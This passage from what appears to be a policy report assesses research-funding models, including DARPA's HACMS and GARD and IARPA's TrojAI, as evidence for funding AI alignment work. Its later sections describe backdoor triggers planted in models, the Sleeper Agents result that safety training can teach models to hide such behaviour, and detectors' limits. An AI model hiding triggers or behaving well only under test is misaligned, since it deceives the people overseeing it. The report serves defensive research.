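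Studying companies that ARPA-E turned down could help separate the effect of its selection from the effect of its management. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) follows 25 young companies that won awards in 2010 and compares them with other clean-technology startups, including some that another Energy Department office had funded and some that ARPA-E had rejected but publicly encouraged.

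From 2011 to 2014, the ARPA-E startups filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies (plausible range 1.5 to 3.2 times), after adjusting for earlier patents and investment. The rejected applicants and the companies funded by the other office showed no such advantage, so neither applying to ARPA-E nor receiving government money seems enough to explain the difference.

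Goldstein and colleagues still can't rule out that the directors were good at picking inventive companies. An earlier study found that directors chose projects mainly on their own judgment rather than outside reviewers' scores. That judgment could have drawn on information about the companies that isn't in any database. Directors may also have encouraged companies to patent because ARPA-E promotes patents as a sign of its success, which is the risk Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

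The ARPA-E startups had no detectable business advantage over similar companies. They were about as likely to survive or to reach a sale or stock market listing, and they raised similar amounts of venture capital. But the sample of 25 startups is too small to be conclusive, and the estimate for venture capital is consistent with anything from 30% less than similar companies to five times as much. The startups were more likely to survive than applicants ARPA-E had rejected, and they raised far more money.

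In an interview with Federal News Network, Goldstein worried about a company with a good idea going under "simply because their ARPA-E award was only three years long" when it needed five. She was describing a possible failure, not one the study had documented, but it illustrates how a manager who can change a project's milestones may still be unable to continue its funding.

The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found clear signs that the agency was making progress toward its goals. By mid-2015, researchers had credited ARPA-E's support in 581 journal articles and 74 patents. But the review committee didn't expect any program to transform the energy sector in only six years. It pointed out that magnetic tape and disks took more than 40 years to store information more cheaply than printed paper, and that both went through long periods when progress seemed to have stalled.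 A panel reviewing either technology during one of those periods might have ended the work.

Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told the committee that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at an agency that seeks transformational innovation. The committee still used papers, patents and later investment as interim signs of progress.

Newer totals are larger. The Association of American Universities, which supports the agency, counts more than 8,800 journal articles and 1,240 patents from over 1,700 projects (AAU (2026)). These totals don't help much with the comparison because they don't show what the same $4.21 billion would have produced in ordinary grants.

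The studies of ARPA-E also overlap in authorship. Goldstein did the statistical work for the National Academies and co-wrote both the comparison of Energy Department awards and the startup study. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) reanalyzed ARPA-E's record, which also began as consulting for the National Academies. The studies have consistent findings, but they aren't several independent tests.

### Separating the ingredients

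A government designing an alignment program has to decide how long its awards last, who chooses the topic, when to stop projects and how freely teams can change direction. The table shows how these features differed in each comparison.

| Comparison | Length | Who chose the topic | Stopping projects | Changing direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHMI and NIH | HHMI longer | HHMI scientists, during the appointment; NIH applicants, in advance | HHMI more tolerant of failure | Easier at HHMI |
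| Survey of professors | Varied at random | The professor in every case | Not tested | Not tested |
| Air Force competitions | Open awards shorter | Companies in open competitions; the Air Force in the others | Two phases in both | Not tested |
| ARPA-E and other energy offices | Adjusted for in the National Academies analysis | ARPA-E directors set technical targets | ARPA-E directors could stop projects early | ARPA-E directors could change projects |

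Only the survey isolates the effect of grant length, and its grants were hypothetical. The Air Force study comes closest to isolating topic choice. No comparison isolates gates or the freedom to change direction, because both varied along with other features. HHMI kept supporting scientists whose early work had gone badly, while ARPA-E directors could stop funding a failing project within months. Both funders have impressive records, so neither leniency nor strictness toward failure seems essential to good research.

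HHMI let the scientist change plans, and ARPA-E let the director change them. The Convergence Accelerator gave teams less freedom to change theirs. This evidence is suggestive at best, but it fits Azoulay and colleagues' view that flexible administration matters to the ARPA model.

### How closely these fields resemble alignment

Of the three fields, biomedicine produces results most like those of foundational alignment research, since both produce findings that other scientists build on. But HHMI's method depends on choosing the right people, and alignment researchers have not had decades to agree on what good work looks like, as biologists have. Citations would also be a less reliable guide in alignment, a small field where a few groups can cite one another heavily. In the survey, longer grants encouraged risk-taking only among tenured professors, so they might do less for the many alignment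 researchers who lack comparable job security.

Energy research, like alignment research, has public benefits that companies can't fully charge for. But an ARPA-E director can compare a new battery with existing ones on cost and storage, so the ARPA-E results apply more to experimental alignment work than to conceptual research. The startups' trouble attracting investors is also weak evidence about alignment, because energy hardware needs factories, while a testing tool like Petri costs almost nothing to copy.

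The Air Force companies are the least similar to researchers seeking understanding. They did applied work for a customer with an enormous budget, and their success depended partly on the prospect of large contracts. AI developers might not pay for a better oversight method, especially if it makes their products slower or more expensive. The lesson about topics probably still holds, since it depends on the funder not knowing the best solution, and no one knows the best solution in alignment.

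A government could get direct evidence by choosing some of the borderline teams at a stage gate by lottery, giving them another year without a review, and comparing their results with those of the teams it stopped. This test would need many more teams than the Convergence Accelerator planned to fund in Phase 2, which would have been too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

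## What evaluations of convergence and translational programs measured

No public study appears to estimate what the Convergence Accelerator achieved. NSF has published descriptions of the program's teams, but neither NSF nor an outside body such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, seems to have compared them with similar teams the program didn't fund.

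NSF planned to evaluate part of the program and later wrote surveys to track the teams' results. The survey questions matter for alignment because an alignment team's main product can be a better understanding of a problem, which a funder can easily miss if it never asks what the team learned.

### The study NSF planned and the one it finished

NSF's *Annual Evaluation Plan FY 2022* (2021) lists the Accelerator as one of three subjects for evaluation. The agency wanted to know how the Phase 1 training course helped researchers develop "new capacities" to meet society's needs.

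NSF planned to survey participants before and after the course. Analysts would also score each team's Phase 1 proposal against its Phase 2 proposal and pitch, using a rubric based on what the course set out to teach. Coaches and instructors would help calibrate the rubric.

A high score would therefore have shown that teams had learned to present their work the way their coaches recommended, not that the work itself was better. Most teams would probably describe a project better after nine months on it even without training, and the plan included no untrained teams for comparison.

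NSF knew how to design a stronger evaluation, because in the same document it proposed a comparison group for a study of its industry partnerships. By January 2024 it had chosen the comparison projects and begun interviews. That study had run late, largely because NSF had to wait for clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a law that limits how much information agencies may demand from the public.

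NSF's *Annual Evaluation Plan FY 2023* (2022) repeated the Accelerator question almost word for word, and NSF's *Annual Evaluation and Evidence Plan FY 2025* (2024) listed the evaluation as completed. The finished study described the teams that took part from fiscal year 2019 to 2021 but didn't test the training.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people on a team | 14 | 50 |
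| Average number of institutions | 3 | 5 |
| Projects led by something other than a university or college | 9% | 28% |

NSF also found that the program had spread geographically. The number of states with an applicant institution rose from 27 in the first year to 40 by the end of the third, and the number with a winner rose from 21 to 27.

The differences between phases could have arisen because the program changed its teams, or because NSF favored certain kinds of teams when it chose which ones advanced. Suppose 100 teams entered Phase 1, nine of them led by companies or nonprofits, and 32 advanced. If all nine advanced, the share of teams led by companies or nonprofits would rise from 9% to 28% without any project changing its leader.

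Selection is a less convincing explanation for the larger teams. If 32 of 100 teams advanced and already had 50 people each, the average across all 100 would have been at least 16, even if the other 68 teams had no members. The actual average was 14, so at that rate of selection some teams must have grown. NSF thinks they found new partners during Phase 1, which is plausible.

The partner figures are harder to compare because NSF measured them differently in each phase. In Phase 1, 48% of proposals had at least one partner from outside academia. In Phase 2, 57% had a private company, 38% had a nonprofit and 37% had both, so 58% had at least one of the two. The increase is modest and, again, may partly reflect which teams NSF picked.

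None of these numbers measures results. NSF told teams to find partners, so the number of partners shows that teams followed the rules. Building a new sensor network may take a team of 50, but a team that size wouldn't help prove a theorem about debate.

### What NSF asked its teams

NSF concluded from the descriptive study that it needed more measures, so it designed five surveys for teams at different stages. The agency said in a Federal Register notice (2023) that the surveys were meant to improve and monitor the program. It also planned interviews and case studies. The government's clearance for this work ran until June 2026, according to ClassWeekly's *Evaluation and Monitoring for the National Science Foundation (NSF) Convergence Accelerator*. NSF doesn't seem to have published the teams' answers.

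In the 51-question end-of-year form, NSF asked how satisfied people were, whether they had a business plan, how many future users they had interviewed, and how many partners, investors and current users they had. Teams also rated their project's current technical readiness, and its readiness at the start as they recalled it, on a nine-step scale from "basic principles considered" to a system proven in real use.

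One question asked how many direct users the team expected in three years, with answers ranging from tens to billions. The next few questions were about the people the project would affect. Respondents could predict an enormous, large, moderate or small change to those people's quality of life, but had no option for no change or a change for the worse. NSF's form for people entering the program also included the answer "I have no idea".

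Alongside the survey's commercial questions, NSF asked how many papers a team had submitted and how it divided its time between exploring what to do and carrying it out. But "exploring" combined basic research, market research and experimental prototyping, so a team proving theorems and a team interviewing customers could give the same answer.

NSF also asked teams what would have happened without the program, by having them rate the Accelerator's effect on their project against other opportunities they might have had. The answers would be worth reading because teams may know what else was available, but they can't know how their project would have turned out. They also had reason to answer favorably. The form required a name, and a Phase 2 team might still have been waiting for its second year of money, although NSF promised that answers wouldn't influence funding.

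In a separate survey about coaching, NSF asked participants to name up to three coaches or other faculty and say how often they met each one, how often they would have liked to meet, and whether that person helped them reach their goals.

NSF did not ask on its end-of-year form whether a team had learned something surprising, ruled out an approach or changed how other researchers saw a problem. The New York University group whose first debate experiment found no benefit would have reported one paper, no users and a readiness level that had barely changed. The form had open boxes for comments, but most of them concerned how NSF could support the team better. Adding a question about what the team had stopped believing over the past year would have helped.

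### Accounts from people who ran the program

The fullest published description of the Accelerator is *The NSF Convergence Accelerator program* (Baru, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), an *AI Magazine* article that covers the topics funded in 2019 and 2020. Its twelve authors include the program's head, Douglas Maughan, and several program directors.

Baru and colleagues report that AI and machine learning played an essential role in almost every project. The program therefore had experience funding AI work, but as a means of solving other problems rather than to study whether an AI system can be trusted. They also write that researchers gained skills they would use throughout their careers, a claim that was hard to support less than three years after the first awards. Baru and colleagues were well placed to explain how the program operated, but they were judging their own efforts when they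 assessed whether it had succeeded.

The training contractor also has an interest in reporting success. The TDI Center at Michigan State University taught teamwork to the program's teams. Its *Team Science Curriculum and Facilitation* quotes two former program directors, one of whom, Mike Pozmantier, says the teams that took the center's principles to heart were among the most successful. That may be true, but teams that embrace a course on cooperation probably cooperate well already, so their success is weak evidence that the training helped.

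Outside bodies have studied the results of these programs only indirectly. The National Academy of Public Administration reviewed the NSF directorate that houses the Accelerator, as Congress required. According to NSF's *Statement from the U.S. National Science Foundation on a recent report*, the reviewers assessed how the directorate was set up and its plans for working with others, not what its programs had achieved. The National Academies' *Measuring Convergence in Science and Engineering* (2021) records a workshop on measuring convergence in the scientific workforce. Funders were still working out what to measure after the program had begun, and NSF paid for a project to develop a theory of how convergence research produces change, along with "preliminary indicators" for tracking it, according to the grant database Grantome.

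### Counting startups and counting approvals

NSF has reported much more about I-Corps, its seven-week course for scientists who might commercialize their research. According to the *Annual Report of the U.S. National Science Foundation* (2024), more than 2,500 teams had taken part since 2012. They had launched nearly 1,400 startups, which had raised $3.16 billion, 10.5 times what the government had spent on the program.

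About a third of that money, $1.016 billion, was public funding. The startups raised about seven times the program's cost from private investors. Neither ratio measures a return to taxpayers, because investors put the money in and expect it back with a profit.

The totals also lack a comparison group. Scientists who sign up for a course on starting a company are more likely than their colleagues to start one anyway. If half of the 1,400 startups would have existed without I-Corps, the program was responsible for creating at most 700, though it may also have improved the others. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a reasonable comparison group. In the same report, NSF lists the Accelerator's topics, partner agencies and number of teams (more than 60 across the four topics begun in fiscal year 2022), but gives no comparable totals.

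NIH had a similar problem with its Clinical and Translational Science Awards. Since 2006, the awards have funded training, shared services and small pilot grants at medical research centers to move discoveries into treatment faster. The Institute of Medicine's 2013 review, *The CTSA Program at NIH*, judged the awards a worthwhile investment but recommended many changes, including a formal, standardized evaluation system.

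NIH then introduced common measures for all the centers, including how long ethics boards took to approve a study, whether trainees stayed in clinical research, and whether pilot grants led to papers and further funding. Approval time is worth measuring because a center can shorten it and patients benefit if good trials start sooner, but it is only weak evidence of whether the trials discovered anything. A convincing comparison group would also be hard to find, because around 60 centers held awards, among them most of the country's leading medical schools.

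An alignment program could track measures comparable to approval times, such as how quickly teams get access to a company's models or how many developers attend its workshops. A manager can use these measures to spot problems early and act on them within a year. They are misleading only when the program reports them as evidence that alignment has advanced.

### Track F and the politics of usable tools

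Politicians closely scrutinized one Accelerator topic, Track F of the 2021 cohort, which concerned trust and authenticity in online communication. A University of Michigan team worked on WiseDex, a tool to help social media companies find posts that broke their rules on misinformation. Another team, led from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, built Course Correct to show journalists where false claims were spreading and help them test corrections.

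In February 2024, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published a staff report, *The Weaponization of the National Science Foundation*. The staff accused NSF of funding AI tools that would let companies and governments censor speech on a large scale. NSF replied that it doesn't engage in censorship and has no role in content policies. Defenders of the projects argued that the tools only supplied information and left decisions to journalists and companies.

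That defense is stronger for Course Correct than for WiseDex. WiseDex wouldn't have deleted posts itself, but a company that can find posts faster will probably remove more of those that break its rules. Whether that is good depends on the rules, which NSF didn't write.

In April 2025, under a new administration, NSF announced that it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if others could use the research to infringe protected speech. It also began canceling grants that didn't fit its new priorities.

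The Accelerator's rules probably made Track F an easier target, because teams had to name their users and promise a working product, so critics could see who would use it and for what. A study of how rumors spread offers critics less to quote. But the 2025 policy covered research on misinformation whether or not it promised a prototype, so ordinary research grants on the subject were exposed too.

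Some alignment tools could draw complaints like those made against WiseDex. A system that detects when a chatbot is lying, for example, needs someone to decide what is true, even on contested political questions. A tool that checks computer code, or a theorem about debate, is less likely to offend anyone. A deliverable-driven program might therefore favor politically safe topics as well as technically safe ones, though one dispute can't show how strong that effect is.

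### From the Accelerator to its successor

In April 2024 NSF announced that it would turn the Accelerator into ten regional programs over three years, each led by a local "anchor" organization. Erwin Gianchandani, who runs the directorate, said the program had demonstrated how "to accelerate research to tangible, impactful solutions" (NSF). In its evaluation plan three months earlier, the agency had said that the program still needed ways to measure product development and whether projects could survive without NSF money.

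The expansion began with events in the Midwest and was supposed to reach the last regions by 2027, but it stalled. NSF later described the regional events as "currently on hold" on its events page, and the TDI Center says the program ended in 2024. NSF's overview still describes the inactive program in the present tense.

In May 2026 NSF launched the Tech Accelerators. Maughan is again in charge, and the program has a similar sequence of stages. The first four topics are agriculture, materials, oceans and scientific instruments. That summer the agency was still looking for organizations to run the accelerators.

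Fewer kinds of results count as success in the new program. NSF's overview of the old program included "knowledge products" among its examples of results, and the survey counted papers. NSF (2026) states in slides for possible applicants to the new program that patents, pilots and other commercial outcomes "replace traditional research outputs such as publications". An alignment team whose main result was a proof would therefore have little to report under the new criteria.

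The slides also include a page of "historical counterfactuals" for each topic. One is about Argo, a global network of floating robots that has measured the oceans for decades. NSF acknowledges Argo's large impact on oceanography but notes that scientific needs drove its design, and suggests that a market-informed approach could have produced a network that also served the economy and national security. This may be right, but it is a guess about a program that didn't exist. Argo is at least as good an example of what scientists can build without having to identify a customer.

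### A fairer test of the Accelerator

NSF has said it will evaluate the Tech Accelerators. It could still learn from the old program, most obviously by comparing teams that narrowly won Phase 2 funding with teams that narrowly lost, as Howell and colleagues did for the Air Force.

Under NSF's 2023 rules, only Phase 1 winners could apply for Phase 2. Comparing applicants on either side of the Phase 2 cut would therefore show the effect of Phase 2 alone, because both groups would have taken the same course and received the same early funding. To judge the course, an evaluator would have to compare applicants on either side of the Phase 1 cut.

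Ratings may not sharply separate funded teams from unfunded ones. At NSF, outside reviewers rate proposals, but program officers then recommend which to fund and can weigh other factors, such as how projects fit together. An evaluator would need the original ratings and would have to compare teams with similar ratings, accepting that some teams won funding over higher-rated ones.

The bigger problem is the small number of teams. *NSF Materials Development Accelerator Project Advances With Six Phase 2 Research Teams* (Smith, 2024) reports that NSF chose six Phase 2 teams for its sustainable materials topic in August 2024. Perhaps two of the six were close calls. Even if each of the thirteen topics had two narrow winners and two narrow losers, the study would have only 26 teams in each group.

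Suppose 30% of the narrow losers went on to produce something that other researchers used. About 66% of the narrow winners would have to do the same for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, so Phase 2 would need to more than double a team's chances. The study would probably miss a smaller but worthwhile effect, so the evaluator should publish the range of effects that the data can't rule out and add detailed histories of individual teams.

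Users are fairly easy to count from public records, which also avoids the low response rates that worried NSF. Knowledge takes more work. For an alignment program, an evaluator could do it this way:

1. When teams pitch for Phase 2, each one writes down the main claims its plan depends on, such as "a weaker judge can spot this kind of error".
2. Outside researchers estimate how likely each claim is to be true.
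3. Three years later, the researchers read what every team has published, winners and losers alike, with names and funders removed, and estimate again.
4. After several more years, the evaluator checks which estimates later evidence supported, and whether anyone built on the work or applied it to a current model.

A team that disproved its own central claim would score well on this test if its result changed the researchers' minds and turned out to be right. Checking whether the result was right matters because persuasive mistakes also change minds. Removing names would only partly hide the teams' identities, because alignment is a small field and many readers would recognize a project from its topic.

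For past Accelerator topics, the evaluator would have to reconstruct the claims from old proposals. The Tech Accelerators could collect them from the start. Their four topics together would still be a small sample, because NSF expects at most ten teams per topic in the first stage and five in the second.

Comparing winners with losers would also not isolate the effect of deliverables, because winners receive both money and milestones. To separate the two effects, NSF could give all winners the same funding but let a randomly chosen half revise their milestones whenever their findings justified it.

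## Finished US programs on explaining, defending and verifying software and AI

Until NSF or another agency runs an experiment of that kind, finished programs offer the closest evidence. US defense and intelligence agencies ran four programs on problems close to alignment. DARPA ran three, which worked on writing software that attackers can't break into, defending AI models against manipulated inputs, and getting AI systems to explain their decisions. IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, ran the fourth, on finding hidden triggers in models.

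Teams in all four programs had to build things and submit them to tests on a schedule. One program started with far more of the science already done than the others, so comparing them is a rough test of whether deadlines work best when the theory already exists.

### HACMS and the proofs behind it

In 2011, researchers showed that they could replace a car's software remotely, partly by exploiting ordinary programming mistakes. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program aimed to keep such mistakes out of drones, helicopters and cars through formal verification, which uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification.

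*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by the program's managers, describes three phases of 18 months each. At the end of every phase, the researchers had to hand working vehicles to a "red team" of professional attackers, who checked whether each vehicle still did its job and how hard it was to break into. The red team could read all the source code and design documents. The rules excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

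The red team first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. It could take over a small quadcopter in flight, for example. The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, inventing new programming languages to do so, and proved that it would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. After 16 months they delivered about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The red team attacked it for another six weeks and couldn't break in.

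For the second phase, the researchers divided one of the quadcopter's computers into two partitions, one for critical software and one for an ordinary, unverified camera program. They gave the red team full control of the camera's partition. In one test the attackers destroyed the camera program in mid-flight, but they couldn't escape the partition or disrupt the flight. Boeing's researchers used a similar software setup on a helicopter big enough for two pilots. The helicopter flew 18 months earlier than planned, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

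In the third phase, researchers studied how the methods could help with ground robots, military trucks, ships' control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Every study ended in a report, and some included a small demonstration. These studies are much weaker evidence of adoption than the attacks are of security, since the staff of a military program can read a report without using the methods.

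The partitions depended on seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do). In 2009, before HACMS began, researchers at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian institute, finished the main proof that the kernel was correct. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and the proof about 480,000. The team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct and nine improving the tools for the proof. Ten people would have needed about 26 months for this work, eight months longer than a HACMS phase, even if they had known from the start that the proof was possible.

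Fisher and colleagues write that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS. CompCert is a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that Xavier Leroy had proved correct at INRIA, a French public research institute. Automated reasoning had also improved. On the same computer, the best solver from 2011 took about 40 seconds to solve 80 standard logic problems, compared with about 1,000 seconds for the best from 2002.

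HACMS is therefore good evidence that short phases can bring mature theory into use. It is much weaker evidence on whether short phases can produce such theory, because public institutes in two other countries had already done the slowest part of the work.

A proof also covers only the specified properties and depends on its assumptions. When other researchers tested C compilers with random programs, they found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified section and in the hardware model. The verified middle section had none of the errors found in every other compiler tested. Specifications can also be hard to write. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can state concisely what it means for a microkernel to be correct.

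An AI developer could use a verified kernel to confine a model's code, much as HACMS confined the camera program. That would help with one problem on UK AISI's agenda, stopping dangerous actions even when a system attempts them. But a kernel can't check whether the advice a model sends through a permitted channel is honest, and alignment researchers have no agreed specification of honesty that a proof could use.

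By 2017 companies were adopting seL4, so the underlying work was clearly useful in practice, though for ordinary software and not for AI models. HACMS also seems to have changed opinions about what proofs can do, since ARIA, a British research agency, later used it as a precedent for seeking mathematical guarantees about AI.

### Theory and tools in GARD

DARPA (2019) announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, or GARD, to develop defenses against broad categories of attack on AI systems. Most existing defenses worked only against the particular attacks their designers had in mind. In DARPA's example, a self-driving car can mistake a slightly altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign, although a person would read it correctly.

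DARPA's *GARD* describes a young field with dozens of attacks and defenses but no comprehensive theory of what makes AI models vulnerable. The program was supposed to lay theoretical foundations, identify the properties that make a model robust, and test new defenses in realistic scenarios. Intel, which led a team with Georgia Tech, described its part as a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort.

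DARPA lists four main products:

- Armory, a platform for running repeatable tests of defenses
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that developers can use to attack and defend their own models
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches that confuse object detectors
- a set of practice examples from Google Research that represent common approaches to defense

None of these is a theory. Academics usually publish what they find, so GARD's teams probably produced some theory that isn't on the list. But if they had explained why models are so easy to fool, DARPA would surely have mentioned it.

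GARD deserves only some of the credit for the tools, because the toolbox began outside the program as a way for academics to share code. DARPA (2021) said GARD was working to develop it into a standard library, and the program seems to have done this translational work well. In March 2024, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had transferred GARD's defenses to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon office responsible for adopting AI.

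Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this outcome when a funder can easily see one part of the work and not the other. A program manager can run a testbed on the day it arrives but may have no way to judge a partial theory of robustness. But the theory may simply have been too hard for anyone to complete in four years. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, called techniques for defending trained models "brand new", which fits the second explanation.

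As of 2026, researchers still have no general defense against manipulated inputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) advises organizations to combine several protections, from checking a model's origin to monitoring its behavior in use, because no single safeguard is enough. GARD passes the test of application through its tools, and later researchers can build on its testbed, but it did little to explain why models are vulnerable.

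### TrojAI's repeated tests

An attacker can plant a hidden trigger in an AI model, such as a phrase or a small image. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, then does what the attacker wants. Many organizations use models that somebody else trained, so they need a way to check a finished model without seeing its training data. IARPA announced the TrojAI program in 2019 to develop such checks. Work started in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the program to cover repairing models.

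A misaligned model that behaves well only during tests would pose a similar problem. Reese and colleagues describe the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, in which researchers trained language models to act helpfully until the prompt suggested that a certain year had arrived. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior and sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

TrojAI ran as a series of public contests. For each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other evaluators built models, some clean and some with hidden triggers. They published some for the teams to learn from, kept others on NIST's computers for scoring, and held back a further set to catch detectors that had merely adapted to the test. Early rounds included many example models, but some later ones included only one clean model and one tampered one. Because the evaluators had planted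 the triggers, they knew the right answer for every model, which alignment researchers rarely do.

The first scoring rule shows how easily a measure can distract people. A detector had to state the probability that a model contained a trigger, and its penalty for each model was:

penalty = −ln(probability it gave to the correct answer)

Suppose a detector classifies 95% of models correctly. If it always reports 99% confidence in its verdict, its average penalty is 0.24. If it reports 95% confidence instead, the penalty falls to 0.20, even though it hasn't found any more triggers. Teams spent significant time on adjustments like this. The evaluators eventually switched to AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random tampered model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

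Teams settled on two main approaches. Some looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. This was fast but worked less well as models grew. Others worked backward from the model to reconstruct the trigger, which took more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach. The table gives the best scores Reese and colleagues report for reconstruction in seven of the rounds.

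| What the models did | Date of round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classified images | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Judged the sentiment of text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Answered questions | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Located objects in images | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Classified images | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Detected malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Generated text (about 7 billion parameters) | April 2024 | 1.00 |

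These scores don't form a trend because the evaluators changed the tasks and triggers and often gave teams fewer examples to learn from. The scores also come from rounds in which reconstruction worked reasonably well, which made up a little over half of the total.

The perfect score on language models depended on strong triggers. For that round, the evaluators included only tampered models whose triggers each worked more than 95% of the time. They later tested the four leading teams' best detectors, which had all scored 1.00, on models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. This is a serious gap, because an unreliable trigger may be enough for an attacker who can try many times. However, the check used only 12 models, and in a similar check on an earlier question-answering round, the median detector's score fell by less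 than 0.05.

Another limit is that TrojAI didn't test language models with more than 7 billion parameters, and the leading models are far larger. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make older detection methods unworkable.

The contest format helped in several ways. In one round, teams had ten minutes to scan each object-detection model, while some existing methods needed about 50 hours. A team led by Purdue University cut the time to a few hundred seconds with high accuracy. The evaluators also found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from the same team, which supports funding competing approaches.

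The program also produced useful theory. The Purdue group won the language-model rounds by searching for the response an attacker had planted rather than the trigger. It had proved that, under certain assumptions, a tampered model given the first word of the planted response will produce the rest with unusually high probability. The detector therefore tries each word in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word. A less reliable trigger may weaken that pattern, which could explain some of the later failures.

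A theorem from outside the program may have mattered more. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three other theorists proved, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that an attacker can plant triggers that no practical test will find. Reese and colleagues credit such work with showing that it might be more practical to repair models than to detect every trigger. TrojAI then added rounds on repair, which used this score:

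fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of normal accuracy kept

If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the repair's fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. On image classifiers, a simple method that removes some of the model's weights scored 0.52, while one that corrects its internal activity scored at least 0.94. But nobody could be certain that a repaired model was clean, and Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

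Detectors were also sensitive to how the evaluators had trained the models, and often needed considerable work to handle a new type of task. They also raised false alarms, because clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts that act much like planted triggers. For instance, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues say the program had only begun to consider why some triggers are harder to find than others.

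The evaluators also tried probes like those other researchers use as lie detectors. In a sample of 40 language models, the probes could usually tell when a trigger was active, with a median best AUC of 0.993. But the evaluators trained the probes on examples that contained the trigger, which a real investigator wouldn't have. Sparse autoencoders showed some promise but had trouble isolating triggers without similar help.

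TrojAI does well on the test of later work because it released datasets and a public leaderboard, although fewer outside researchers took part than IARPA had hoped. It also gave people reasons to change their minds about accidental triggers and about how hard it is to check language models. It does worst on application to current models, because its detectors worked best on systems that are small by today's standards.

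### Explanations for users

DARPA's Explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to help people who use AI systems know when to trust them. For example, an intelligence analyst has to decide which of a system's alerts to follow up.

Eleven teams each had to produce a model that could explain itself, an interface to present the explanations, and experiments with users. Teams could train neural networks to learn more understandable features, use simpler kinds of model, or experiment on an opaque model from the outside to infer roughly what it was doing. The program ran for 18 months in its first phase and 30 months in its second. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results with help from a separate team of psychologists.

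The experiments were the most unusual requirement. Gunning and Aha argue in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that nobody can measure an explanation's value automatically, because that value depends on whether the explanation helps a person. Teams therefore compared people who received full explanations, partial explanations or none, and people who used a standard system that couldn't explain itself. They measured satisfaction, task performance, trust and how well people could predict what the system would do.

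One team came from Charles River Analytics, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Brown University. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team started with an AI agent that played the video game Amidar well and seemed to dodge enemies on purpose. The team wanted to produce explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on if the enemy hadn't been there". But the explanations made no sense, and after a lot of debugging the researchers began to suspect that the problem was in the agent.

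The team made small changes to the game that should have made it easier, such as removing the enemies, but the agent's score collapsed every time. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations without learning any general rule, so there was no deeper reason for its choices to explain. The team then compared other learning methods and found that all of them could fail this way, though some generalized better than others.

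This negative result was valuable because it showed that skillful behavior can be poor evidence of what a system has learned. The team found it by trying to build what DARPA had ordered, and a researcher who never had to make an explanation work might have missed it. A program that rejected teams for producing a bad explanation would also have missed it.

The team's first test with users also went badly, because the game was too complex for anyone to understand the AI in about an hour. For the final study, the team recruited people with 50 to 100 hours' experience of the strategy game StarCraft II. Players could hand some of their soldiers to an AI helper that the researchers had designed to fail in about a third of the rounds. After seeing explanations, players became better at predicting when the helper would fail and scored higher. Some moved their own soldiers to prevent the conditions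 that made it fail. The team found no significant improvement without explanations.

But players' wrong ideas about the helper were hard to correct. Some rejected correct explanations because they thought a human would never fail that way, and the researchers had to guide people through the interface before it helped. The researchers also knew what a correct explanation looked like, because they had planted the failures themselves using simple rules. Anthropic's 2025 exercise with a hidden goal had the same advantage, which an investigator studying a real misaligned model would lack.

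Later studies of explanations have had mixed results:

- Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found that experts did better on inspection tasks when heatmaps showed them which parts of an image had influenced the AI.
- *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, even wrong ones.
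- *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that covers 20 papers on explanations, reports that they increased trust in several studies, but slowed people down or failed to improve trust in others.

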